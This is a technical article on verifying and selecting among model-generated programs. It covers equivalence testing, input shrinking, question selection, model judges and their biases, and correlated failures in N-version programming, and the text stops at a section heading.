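For the interval task, testing can prove that two programs agree on every list up to a given length. A, B, C and D only compare and copy endpoints, so their behaviour depends on the order of the endpoints, not their size. Two intervals have four endpoints, and the numbers 0 to 3 can represent every possible order, including ties. The 43 lists from the section on generating inputs therefore cover all lists of up to two intervals, however large the numbers. Covering up to three intervals requires the numbers 0 to 5 and 3,616 lists, which take only a moment to run.

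If E also only compares and copies endpoints, agreement with A on these lists proves that the two are equivalent for lists of up to three intervals. These tests would miss a bug that appears only with four intervals. Showing that the programs are equivalent for lists of every length requires a proof by induction, which a person or a proof assistant has to supply.

### When to stop searching

The search has to stop at some point, even if it has found neither a difference between the programs nor a proof that they are equivalent. Returns diminish quickly. Mokav used 17 inputs for each pair of programs it distinguished in its first round, and more than 400 per pair in its last three rounds.

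Published detection rates give a rough estimate of how likely two programs are to differ after a search finds no difference. Suppose there is an even chance that the programs differ, and that a search finds 82% of real differences, as Mokav did with GPT-3.5. If the search finds nothing, the chance that they differ falls from 50% to about 15%. With the 92% rate DIFUZZI achieved on separately written pairs, it falls to about 7%. If both searches found nothing and their misses were independent, the chance would be about 1.4%, but a difference that is hard for one method to find is often hard for the other. Programs that have already agreed on fifty inputs are also harder to tell apart than a typical benchmark pair.

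None of this says how often users would meet a remaining difference. For that, one needs the 3/*n* bound. A workable rule is to stop when both of these have failed to find a difference:

- a fixed effort of targeted search, such as four rounds with a model, a thousand inputs from a script and a minute of fuzzing;
- 3/ε random inputs from real use, where ε is the disagreement rate that one is willing to accept.

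The random inputs cover one pair chosen in advance. If the same inputs have to vouch for many programs at once, luck has more chances to let one through. A bound that Chan and Cotterell use covers this case. For *k* equally plausible programs that all agree with a fixed representative on *n* random inputs, it limits the disagreement rate of each, with 95% confidence, to

(3 + ln *k*)/*n*.

With *k* = 40 and *n* = 300, the limit is about 2.2%. Bringing it down to 1% takes about 670 inputs.

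### Shrinking the input

Generated inputs are often hard to read. Suppose that a script separates A and D with `[(310, 402), (17, 95), (512, 871), (95, 140), (530, 644), (900, 950)]`. Only two of the six intervals matter, and a short function can find them:

```python
def shrink(intervals, differs):
    for i in range(len(intervals)):
        shorter = intervals[:i] + intervals[i + 1:]
        if differs(shorter):
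            return shrink(shorter, differs)
    return intervals
```

Here `differs` runs the validator and both programs, and returns true if the input is valid and the results differ. The shrinking function removes intervals until no single removal preserves the difference, which leaves `[(512, 871), (530, 644)]`. Lowering each number as far as possible while keeping the results different, and repeating until nothing changes, gives `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`. For long inputs, *delta debugging* is faster because it tries to remove large blocks before single items.

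Shrinking needs the validator because lowering numbers can otherwise produce an interval that ends before it starts. If the programs can give different outputs on the same input, `differs` also has to repeat each run, or a stray output will make the shrinker keep or reject the wrong input.

Shrinking can also replace one disagreement with another. On `[(5, 7), (1, 2), (8, 20), (9, 10)]`, C omits the interval `(1, 2)` and D cuts `(8, 20)` short, so both are wrong. The function shrinks this to `[(8, 20), (9, 10)]`, on which C is right. Someone who sees only the shrunk input could conclude that C is the better program. It is safer to keep the original input as well and run the winner on it again.

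### Choosing which input to ask about

A search may produce dozens of distinguishing inputs, and deciding the right output for each takes a person's time or a model call. The best input to ask about first is the one that leaves the fewest programs whatever the answer turns out to be. With a small pool, one can simply count:

```python
from collections import Counter

def best_input(programs, inputs):
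    def largest_group(text):
        return max(Counter(record(p, text) for p in programs).values())
    return min(inputs, key=largest_group)
```

For the five interval programs, three inputs compare as follows. The last column is the expected information in bits, if all five programs are equally likely to be right:

| Input | Programs grouped by output | Most programs left | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
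| `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]` | {A, B, C, E}, {D} | 4 | 0.72 |
| `[(1, 2), (0, 3)]` | {A, B, E}, {C}, {D} | 3 | 1.37 |
| `[(2, 3), (0, 4), (4, 5)]` | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 2 | 1.92 |

The third input is unsorted and contains both a nested and a touching interval, so one question about it settles what could otherwise take three. Such inputs save more questions when the pool of possible behaviours is larger. Finding the right one among 1,000 behaviours could take 999 questions if each question removed only one, but ten would be enough if each halved the pool.

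This problem comes from interactive program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program by asking a user what the output should be on chosen inputs. There are usually too many possible programs to list, so *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses randomly sampled programs to choose the questions. Its algorithm SampleSy approximates a known strategy for building good decision trees and is fast enough for interactive use. A second algorithm, EpsSy, needs fewer questions but has a bounded risk of error.

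Chan and Cotterell replace equal weights with the probabilities that a language model gives to the programs. They choose the input with the highest expected information, remove the programs that the answer contradicts, and stop when one behaviour holds more than half of the remaining probability. If the right behaviour starts with probability *p*, no more than one half, and every answer carries at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

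⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2*p*))⌋ + 1.

If an answer carries one bit, the programs gave it a probability of at most one half, so removing the programs it contradicts at least doubles the share of the right behaviour. Starting from 1%, six questions raise the share to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. If each answer carries only a tenth of a bit, because 93% of the probability is on one output, the limit is 57 questions.

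They tested the method on *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent must reconstruct a hidden function by querying it. Accuracy rose for most models, by up to 22 points over an agent that relied on the model alone, and the method used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The main limitation was the models' poorly calibrated probabilities. Even if every query is answered correctly, the method returns a wrong behaviour when that behaviour started with a higher probability than the right one and no query exposed it.

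When two inputs split the programs almost equally well, the shorter one is the better choice to show a person, even if it is slightly less informative. Most people can answer `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]` at a glance, but the three-interval list takes some care, and a wrong answer removes the correct program from the pool.

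## Deciding which output is right

On the shrunk input `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`, programs A, B, C and E return `[(0, 3)]` and D returns `[(0, 2)]`. The search has found a difference, and the next step is *adjudication*, which means deciding which of the two outputs, if either, meets the specification. Apart from asking a person, there are four ways to do it:

| Method | On `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]` | Cost | Where it fails |
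|---|---|---|---|
| Majority among the candidates | Four programs to one for `[(0, 3)]` | None | Most candidates share an error |
| A model predicts the output | It works out `[(0, 3)]` from the task | One model call | Long calculations |
| A model chooses between the outputs | It prefers `[(0, 3)]` to `[(0, 2)]` | One or two calls | Both outputs are wrong, or the task is silent |
| Known properties of a right answer | `[(0, 2)]` has lost the stretch from 2 to 3 | Writing the check | A wrong output has the properties too |

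The vote takes almost no extra computation because the programs have already run, but it only applies the largest-cluster rule again, this time to a single input. The other three methods consult the task description again.

### Properties of a right answer

One can often check part of an answer without knowing the whole of it. Merged intervals must cover every interval in the input, and they must come in order without overlapping:

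```python
def plausible(intervals, merged):
    covered = all(any(s <= start and end <= e for s, e in merged)
                  for start, end in intervals)
    ordered = all(left[1] <= right[0]
                  for left, right in zip(merged, merged[1:]))
    return covered and ordered
```

This check rejects every wrong output that C and D give on valid lists, because each one leaves out part of some interval. On touching intervals it accepts both A's output and B's, as it should, since the task leaves that case open. The check is a complete oracle, meaning that it accepts every correct output, but it is not sound, because it also accepts some wrong ones. For example, it would accept a single interval from 0 to a million for any list within that range.

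In *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, Li, Key and Ellis (2022) had a model write such checks, on the grounds that models predict exact outputs badly but can state reasonable constraints on them. For each program, their system combined the share of these checks it passed, the share of ordinary tests it passed, the size of its cluster and the probability the model assigned to its text. With a threshold strict enough to return no wrong programs on HumanEval, the system still returned a right one for 44.4% of the solvable tasks. This result comes from all four measures together, so it does not show how much the checks contributed.

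Model-written checks can also be less independent than they look. The paper's sample check for subtracting two lists compares the lengths and then recomputes every difference. Recomputing the differences is another solution to the task, so it can contain the same misreading of the task as the candidates.

### Predicting the output

When a model predicts an input's output from the task alone, the input and the predicted output form an ordinary test. If the prediction is wrong, correct programs fail the test.

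A comparison in *BACE* shows the danger of treating model-written tests as correct. AgentCoder, an earlier system, does this and repairs programs until they pass. With GPT-OSS-120b, it solved 52.1% of 80 recent contest problems, while simply asking the model for a program solved 57.5%. With GPT-5 mini, however, AgentCoder raised the score from 45.0% to 57.5%. Predicted outputs can be useful evidence, but a single one is a weak reason to discard a program.

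### Why two outputs are easier to compare than two programs

A model that judges two programs by reading them has to work out what each one does and then compare that with the task. Running the programs does the first step without error.

In a sample prompt from Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, the task is to find the maximum difference between pairs in a list. One program computes `a - b` and the other computes `abs(b - a)`. The difference in the code is easy to overlook, but on `[(3, 5), (1, 7), (3, 10), (1, 2)]` the first program returns −1, which looks wrong for a maximum difference, and the second returns 7.

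Choosing between two outputs is also easier than predicting one, because the judge only has to consider where they differ. For the nested intervals, the judge decides whether the merged interval ends at 2 or at 3. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the traditional alternative, asking whether one given output is correct, could take a very large number of questions to find the right one.

The advantage shrinks when checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. Another of their tasks is to sum all amicable numbers up to a limit. Two numbers are amicable if each equals the sum of the other's proper divisors. For a limit of 300 the answer is 504, but a judge choosing between the outputs 504 and 220 still has to find the pair 220 and 284. Small inputs make this easier, which is another reason to shrink them.

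### S∗: repair, then compare

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S∗*, built a system for contest problems around comparing outputs. (The earlier comparison with DiffCodeGen ran it without its public tests, the examples that come with a problem.) In its full form it works as follows:

1. A model writes 16 programs.
2. The system runs each program on the public tests, and the model repairs those that fail, in up to two rounds.
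3. GPT-4o mini writes test inputs, and the system groups the programs by their outputs.
4. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and GPT-4o mini writes inputs meant to separate the two.
5. The system runs both programs on those inputs. GPT-4o mini sees the results and picks the better program, whose group earns a point.
6. The system returns a random program from the group with the most points.

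On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, two models with 14 billion parameters scored as follows (pass@1, in percent):

| Stage | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 44.8 | 63.2 |
| With repair | 51.5 | 66.2 |
| With repair and selection | 64.6 | 82.8 |

The selection stage therefore adds 13.1 and 16.6 points. But the middle row has the same figures as a baseline that repairs only one program, so this gain seems to include the benefit of having 16 programs instead of one. Much of the gain may come from discarding programs that fail the public tests.

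A separate experiment isolates the choice better. It used eight programs per problem and a different set of LiveCodeBench problems, and every rule first discarded the programs that failed the public tests:

| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survivor | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Most model-written tests passed | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
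| Judge compares programs | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Judge compares outputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

For every model that wrote the programs, comparing outputs beat picking a random survivor by 2.2 to 5.4 points and beat comparing programs by 1.0 to 2.8 points. These results support the argument for comparing outputs, though the margins are small and come from single runs. The paper also claims that model-written tests brought no improvement over the public tests, and reports an average of 53.1% for them. However, the four scores average 55.3%, 1.5 points better than the public tests alone.

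A strong judge seems to matter less than expected. When the six Qwen2.5-Coder models made their own selections instead of leaving them to GPT-4o mini, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 3.0 points.

A better judge could still improve results on harder problems. In the preprint, Li, Cao and colleagues compared S∗ on CodeContests with a perfect selector, which always picks a correct program if one was generated. With o1-mini writing the programs, S∗ solved 48.5% of the problems and the perfect selector solved 58.2%.

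### ExPairT-LLM: a tournament between clusters

ExPairT-LLM, the system by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, asks a model two kinds of question. A *pairwise membership query* shows the task, some inputs and two lists of outputs, and asks which list fits the task better. A *pairwise equivalence query* shows two programs and asks for a valid input on which they differ. The system uses them like this:

1. Run all the candidates on a few initial inputs and put those with equal outputs in one cluster.
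2. Hold a tournament. Pose a membership query for every pair of clusters, and give the winner of each a point.
3. Keep the cluster with the most points and discard the others.
4. Pose equivalence queries that compare the first program in the remaining cluster with each of the others. Run both programs on any input that the model proposes.
5. If an input separates two programs, split the cluster on that input and return to step 2. If none does, return the first program.

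Suppose the initial inputs for the interval task are `[(1, 4), (2, 6)]` and `[(5, 7), (1, 2)]`. C drops an interval on the second input, so the clusters are {A, B, D, E} and {C}, and one membership query removes C. An equivalence query on A and B then produces `[(1, 4), (4, 6)]`, which separates B from A, D and E. The judge has to choose one output, although the task permits both. If it chooses A's, the next equivalence query compares A with D and produces `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`, and the system removes D. The last equivalence query finds no input on which A and E differ, so the system returns A.

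That took six questions and discarded B without anyone learning that the task was unclear. A practical version should therefore let the judge answer that the task does not specify which output is right.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested the system on HumanEval with 25 candidate programs per task from each of five older models, and with o1-mini as the judge. The system needed 25.7 queries on average, 16.1 about membership and 9.6 about equivalence. Its pass@1 was between 89.1% and 94.1%, depending on which model wrote the programs. B⁴, which weighs programs against model-written tests, was the best earlier method they tested and scored between 64.0% and 80.8%.

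Replacing the tournament with a choice of the largest cluster lowered pass@1 by 24.6 points on average, and removing the equivalence queries lowered it by 7.7. For programs written by these weak models, a vote among the candidates was therefore a much worse way to decide which output was right than having a model examine the outputs.

The comparison with B⁴ is not quite fair, because the judge, o1-mini, is far stronger than the models that wrote the programs, and B⁴ had no such judge. In a second experiment, a single model wrote ten candidate programs, supplied the test inputs and judged the outputs. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose from 66.7% to 95.8% for o1-mini and from 71.4% to 92.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains varied a lot, with DeepSeek-R1 improving by 32.7 points on LiveCodeBench but only 8.0 on 150 tasks sampled from APPS, another benchmark.

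All of these scores exclude tasks where every candidate was right or every candidate was wrong. No selection method can change the outcome on those tasks, so excluding them is reasonable when comparing methods, but it makes the benefit to a user look larger than it is. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, all candidates are right on 60 and all are wrong on 20. If selection raises the success rate on the other 20 from 50% to 90%, the overall rate rises only from 70% to 78%. Excluding the tasks with no correct candidate also hides how often the system would return a wrong program with high confidence.

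### What the theorems guarantee

If the judge never errs and the pool contains a correct program, ExPairT-LLM returns a correct program. The cluster with the correct program wins all its comparisons, so it survives every tournament. If that cluster also contains a wrong program, at least one of its programs differs from the first one, and an equivalence query finds the difference and splits the cluster. Each split makes the cluster smaller, so the process ends. Each pair of programs needs at most one query of each type, so 25 candidates need at most 300 of each.

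Another theorem allows for mistakes in the tournament. Suppose there are *n* wrong clusters and one right one, the right cluster wins each comparison with probability *p*, comparisons between two wrong clusters are coin flips, and all results are independent. For any whole number *j* from 1 to *n* − 1, the right cluster then gets the highest score with probability at least

*P*(*X* ≥ *j* + 2) × (1 − *n* × *P*(*Y* ≥ *j* + 1)),

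where *X* is the number of comparisons that the right cluster wins out of *n*, and *Y* is the number of heads in *n* − 1 coin flips. The second factor limits the risk that some wrong cluster beats more than *j* other wrong ones. If none does, no wrong cluster can score more than *j* + 1, even by beating the right one, so *j* + 2 wins are enough.

On HumanEval, o1-mini's probability *p* of answering a membership query correctly was 0.87 for programs by CodeLlama and 0.96 for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. The paper reports that the right cluster wins at least 89% of tournaments when *p* is at least 0.9 and there are 25 or more wrong clusters, but a pool of 25 programs can't contain 25 wrong clusters and a right one. The average number of queries suggests that four to eight clusters were typical. Small tournaments correct few of o1-mini's wrong answers. With two clusters and *p* = 0.87, the right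 one wins 87% of the time. With three, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the right one wins about 79% of the time if ties are broken at random.

A similar formula covers the equivalence queries. Let *m* be the size of the cluster and *d* the number of wrong programs in it. Let *r* be the probability that a query separates a right program from a wrong one, and *r*′ the probability that it separates two wrong ones. The system finds at least one separating input with probability

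(1 − (1 − *r*)ᵈ) × (*m* − *d*)/*m* + (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ⁻ᵈ(1 − *r*′)ᵈ⁻¹) × *d*/*m*.

The first term covers the case where the first program in the cluster is right, and the second the case where it is wrong. The measured values of *r* were 0.72 for CodeLlama's programs and 0.61 for DeepSeek-Coder's. With *r* = 0.61 and one wrong program among five, the system finds a difference 68% of the time. When it finds none, it returns the first program, which is probably right. It returns a wrong program without finding a difference only about 0.5% of the time. This rises to 31% if four of the five programs share one bug, so that *r*′ is zero.

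Both formulas assume that the judge's errors are independent. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen justify this by noting that each query is a separate call to a model that has no memory between calls. One answer therefore can't influence the next, but the errors can still have a common cause, since the model may misread the task the same way in every call. Suppose a judge misreads 13% of tasks, gets every question about them wrong, and makes no other errors. Its average accuracy matches the measured 0.87, but the right cluster loses every comparison on the misread tasks, however many clusters take part.

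The coin-flip assumption is also doubtful, because some wrong outputs are more plausible than others. If the most plausible wrong cluster beats all the other wrong ones, it needs only one mistaken comparison with the right cluster to win the tournament.

### Fewer questions, no second chance

Showing the judge all the different outputs at once can reduce the number of questions. SYNTRA, a system described in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025), does this. It picks the input whose answer will remove the most behaviours in the worst case, much as `best_input` does, and breaks ties in favour of short outputs. A model then chooses one of the outputs, and the system discards every program that gave a different one.

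However, one wrong answer permanently removes the correct program. If answers are independent and each is right 96% of the time, all five answers in a set of five are right 82% of the time. At 87% accuracy per answer, all five are right only about half the time.

SYNTRA also assumes that the pool contains a correct behaviour, and it replaces a reply that matches no candidate with the most similar candidate output. If a judge correctly works out `[(1, 10)]` but the programs output only `[(2, 10)]` and `[(1, 3)]`, its vote would therefore go to one of those wrong outputs. It would be better to treat such a reply as a warning that every candidate may be wrong.

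### How model judges go wrong

Judges are sensitive to the order of the options. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) swapped the positions of a correct and an incorrect program and found that many judges' accuracy changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed least, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first position when judging new programs and the second when judging repairs. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the judges' error to order, with gaps between two measures of accuracy of 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and 10% to 45% for models trained as judges. However, it measured accuracy against developers' preferences rather than correctness.

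ExPairT-LLM is exposed to this bias, because it asks about each pair once and always puts the cluster that it formed earlier in first place. Asking twice, in both orders, is a cheap precaution:

```python
def adjudicate(ask, task, text, one, two):
    first = ask(task, text, [one, two])
    second = ask(task, text, [two, one])
    return first if first == second else "undecided"
```

Here `ask` returns one of the two outputs, "neither", or "the task does not say". An undecided case can go to another model or to a person.

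Other biases come from the appearance of the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own answers as known weaknesses, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) adds that leading prompts can sway a verdict. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in *CodeJudgeBench* varied with which model wrote the programs, which suggests that style affected its verdicts. Much of the wider evidence concerns ordinary text, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) points out, so the size of these effects on code is less certain.

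Showing the judge only outputs should remove much of this, since `[(0, 3)]` looks the same whichever model wrote the program. The judge should not see model names or cluster sizes either. A judge who knows that four out of five programs returned the same output may simply follow the majority, in which case its verdict adds no new evidence.

### BACE: keeping both answers

*BACE* keeps both outputs as rival tests. For A and D, one test expects `[(0, 3)]` on the nested input and the other expects `[(0, 2)]`. *BACE* assigns each program and test a *belief*, which is its estimated probability that the program is correct or the test is valid. Beliefs start at 20%, and each time a program passes or fails a test, *BACE* updates the beliefs for both.

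The rule allows for misleading passes. A correct program always passes a valid test, but it passes an invalid test with probability α = 0.1. A wrong program passes a valid test with probability β = 0.2 and an invalid one with probability γ = 0.25. With logit(*b*) = ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)), the new belief in a program is

logit(*b*_new) = logit(*b*_old) + η × (sum of Δ over its tests),

where η is a learning rate of at most 1. For a test with belief *t*,

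- a pass gives Δ = ln[(*t* + α(1 − *t*)) / (β*t* + γ(1 − *t*))];
- a failure gives Δ = ln[(1 − α)(1 − *t*) / ((1 − β)*t* + (1 − γ)(1 − *t*))].

Each fraction is the probability of that result if the program is correct, divided by its probability if the program is wrong. The rule for tests is the same, except that the belief that the program is correct replaces *t*, and α and β are swapped.

The system treats the task's own examples, called anchors, as certainly valid, with α and γ set to zero. If a program fails one, its probability of being correct drops to zero. If it passes one, its odds of being correct are multiplied by 1/β = 5. All five interval programs pass the task's example, so with η = 1 each program's probability rises from 20% to 56%.

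The programs' results are now used to update the belief in each of the two rival tests. If a program with a 56% belief passes a test, the test's odds are multiplied by about 3.9, and if it fails, they are multiplied by 0.43. Four programs pass the test that expects `[(0, 3)]` and one fails it, so belief in that test rises from 20% to 96%, while belief in the rival test falls to 3%. If a later program also starts at 56%, the two tests raise its belief to about 87% if it behaves like A on this input and lower it to 3% if it behaves like D.

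For stability, the system scores programs using the belief values assigned to the tests at the start of a round, and it counts each result only once. Taken literally, this means that the new tests raise the scores of A and D by the same small amount, and that only programs written later are scored using the new tests' full weight.

With these settings, if the belief in a test is below about 16%, passing it lowers the belief in a program instead of raising it, because a wrong program is then more likely to pass than a correct one.

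The rule is still a vote, weighted by each program's credibility. The touching pair `[(1, 4), (4, 6)]` also divides the programs four to one, so the arithmetic is the same. The test that expects `[(1, 6)]` rises to 96% and B's reading falls to 3%, although the task permits both. The sum also treats the four programs as independent evidence, which they are not, because they come from one model.

*BACE* runs for ten rounds, in which a model alternately revises the programs and the tests. On the 80 contest problems, it solved 66.7% with GPT-5 mini, 72.5% with GPT-OSS-120b and 29.6% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over three runs. CodeSIM, the strongest competing method, solved 64.2%, 67.5% and 24.2% with the same models. The lead with GPT-5 mini is two problems, well within the variation between runs.

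On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120b solved 44.1% when the system revised only the programs and 49.6% when it also revised the tests, again a difference of two problems. No experiment removed only the rival tests, so how much they contribute is unknown.

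## When the programs agree and are all wrong

The methods so far all start from a difference between two programs. If all five interval programs had left out `max`, each would return `[(0, 2)]` on `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`. No search would find a distinguishing input, and a judge would have nothing to compare. A *shared failure* is an input on which two or more candidate programs are wrong at once. The more common shared failures are, the weaker the evidence that agreeing programs are correct. Engineers were counting shared failures long before models wrote code.

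### N-version programming

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system returns the output that most of them produce. Unlike the selection methods described earlier, which keep only one program, this method keeps every version in use, so it can return the right output even when each version has a fault, as long as most versions are correct on that input.

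The method is promising if the versions fail independently, meaning that when one version fails on an input, another is no more likely to fail on it. If three such versions each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more of them fail on the same input only about three times in a million. Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recounts that interest in the method was mostly confined to safety-critical systems until AI models made programs cheap to write.

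Some supporters also argued that a second version makes testing easier, because testers can run both versions on many inputs and accept the output as correct whenever they agree. Choosing the largest cluster rests on a similar assumption. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that two earlier experiments had accepted agreement as proof of correctness, so they could have missed any error that both versions made.

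### Twenty-seven students and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published the first rigorous test of independence in 1986. Their task, the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar points and a set of parameters. It evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether there are three points that don't all fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes/no results, and the run counts as a failure if any of them is wrong.

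Students at two universities wrote 27 versions in Pascal without discussing the work. They received fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers to six digits. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of tests for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. They then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

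Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs, which is about 100 standard deviations fewer.

At most eight versions failed on the same input, which happened twice, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting can be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they limited that claim to the task they had tested. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate accounts of their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

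Around half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the comparison keeps only six digits. Three points lie on a line if they form an angle of zero or 180 degrees, and more than one program checked for only one of the two. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

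The faults that only one program had were often plain slips, such as the wrong index into an array. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests catch slips easily, while misconceptions survive. If so, filtering candidates through a task's public tests leaves fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them are common to several programs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that even programs with apparently different logical errors had correlated failures, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

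### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why this should be expected. Let *t*(*x*) be the share of all the programs someone might write for a task that fail on input *x*. For a model, these are all the programs it might return for one prompt. *t* is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

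1. Draw one program at random. It fails on *x* with probability *t*(*x*), so its overall failure rate is the mean of *t* over all inputs.
2. Draw a second program separately. On the same *x*, both fail with probability *t*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) = *t*(*x*)².
3. Average over all inputs. The two fail together at a rate equal to the mean of *t*².
4. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

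   P(both fail) = (mean of *t*)² + variance of *t*.

If the programs failed independently, the result would be only (mean of *t*)². The extra term disappears only if *t* is the same on practically every input, that is, if no input is harder than another. Programs can therefore fail together even if none was copied from another.

Suppose *t*, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest. A program then fails 5% of the time. Two programs fail together on 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% of inputs, ten times the 0.25% we would expect if their failures were independent. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 5% to 50%.

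A vote among three programs is wrong when at least two of them fail, which on a given input has probability 3*t*² − 2*t*³. At *t* = 0.5 this equals 0.5, so the vote fails on half of the hard inputs, or 5% overall. Two additional programs have bought nothing, although under independence they would have cut the failure rate to 0.7%. The next table shows four ways in which programs can have the same 5% failure rate:

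| Where programs fail | One program | Two at once | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.05 on all inputs | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| *t* = 0.25 on 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| *t* = 0.5 on 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| *t* = 0.8 on 6.25% | 5% | 4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 6.25% |

In the last row, most programs are wrong on the hard inputs, so each additional program makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average if *t* never exceeds one half. If *t* is below one half for some inputs and above it for others, adding programs can help at first and then hurt. In one of their examples, seven programs were better than any other number.

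Even when every *t* is small, voting can help far less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible set of values with *t* never above 0.1 and an average failure rate of two in 10,000. A vote of five versions cut that rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

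Their model treats the versions as a random sample from one population. This assumption holds only loosely for programs written by students at two universities, but very well for programs generated by separate calls to one language model with the same prompt.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions made in different ways, which in present terms could mean two different models. If *t*_A and *t*_B are their failure probabilities on each input, then

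P(both fail) = (mean of *t*_A) × (mean of *t*_B) + covariance of *t*_A and *t*_B.

Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two models that find different inputs hard may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose three models each fail half the time on a tenth of the inputs, and a vote takes one program from each. If all three find the same tenth hard, the vote fails 5% of the time, as before. If two share a hard tenth and the third finds a separate tenth hard, it fails 2.5% of the time. If none of the hard tenths overlap, it never fails. Whether mixing models helps therefore depends on which inputs they find hard, and two experiments in 2026 measured this.

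### The same task, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Launch Interceptor experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding agents, which are tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let a model write, run and revise code. They made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Every agent received the original specification, fifteen examples and the comparison function. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed a screen of 200 random cases. Most of the other 21 produced no program or one that crashed at once, and only four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

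On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many shared failures as the 115 expected if they failed independently, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents fail more independently, because about three-quarters of the expected shared failures involve one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, only about 31 shared failures would be expected.

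The published counts fit a simple reconstruction in which eighteen programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on about ten, and the worst program fails only where no other does. This reconstruction reproduces the number of three-program votes that failed at least once (5,452 out of 17,296) and explains why the paper reports exactly 419 shared failures within each of the three languages.

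The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points, picked at set distances along the list, fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they do not.

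Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is hard to accept for the circumcircle error, since the specification clearly asks whether the points can "be contained within or on a circle". The error looks more like the misconceptions of 1986, because using the circumcircle is a plausible shortcut that gives the right circle only when no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. Ambiguity in the specification is a separate cause of shared failure, and it did affect two other conditions, which compare angles.

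It is also the kind of error that a short screen misses. By the miss-probability formula, a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests with probability (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰, or 92%. Even the worst program, with its 10,469 failures, had a 12% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.010469)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12.

It takes about 7,150 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 419 inputs. Someone without a reference program could have found the error with the same number of tests, because the programs split 30 to 18 on each of the 419. A generator that deliberately produced flat triangles would presumably have needed far fewer.

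### How much the vote helped

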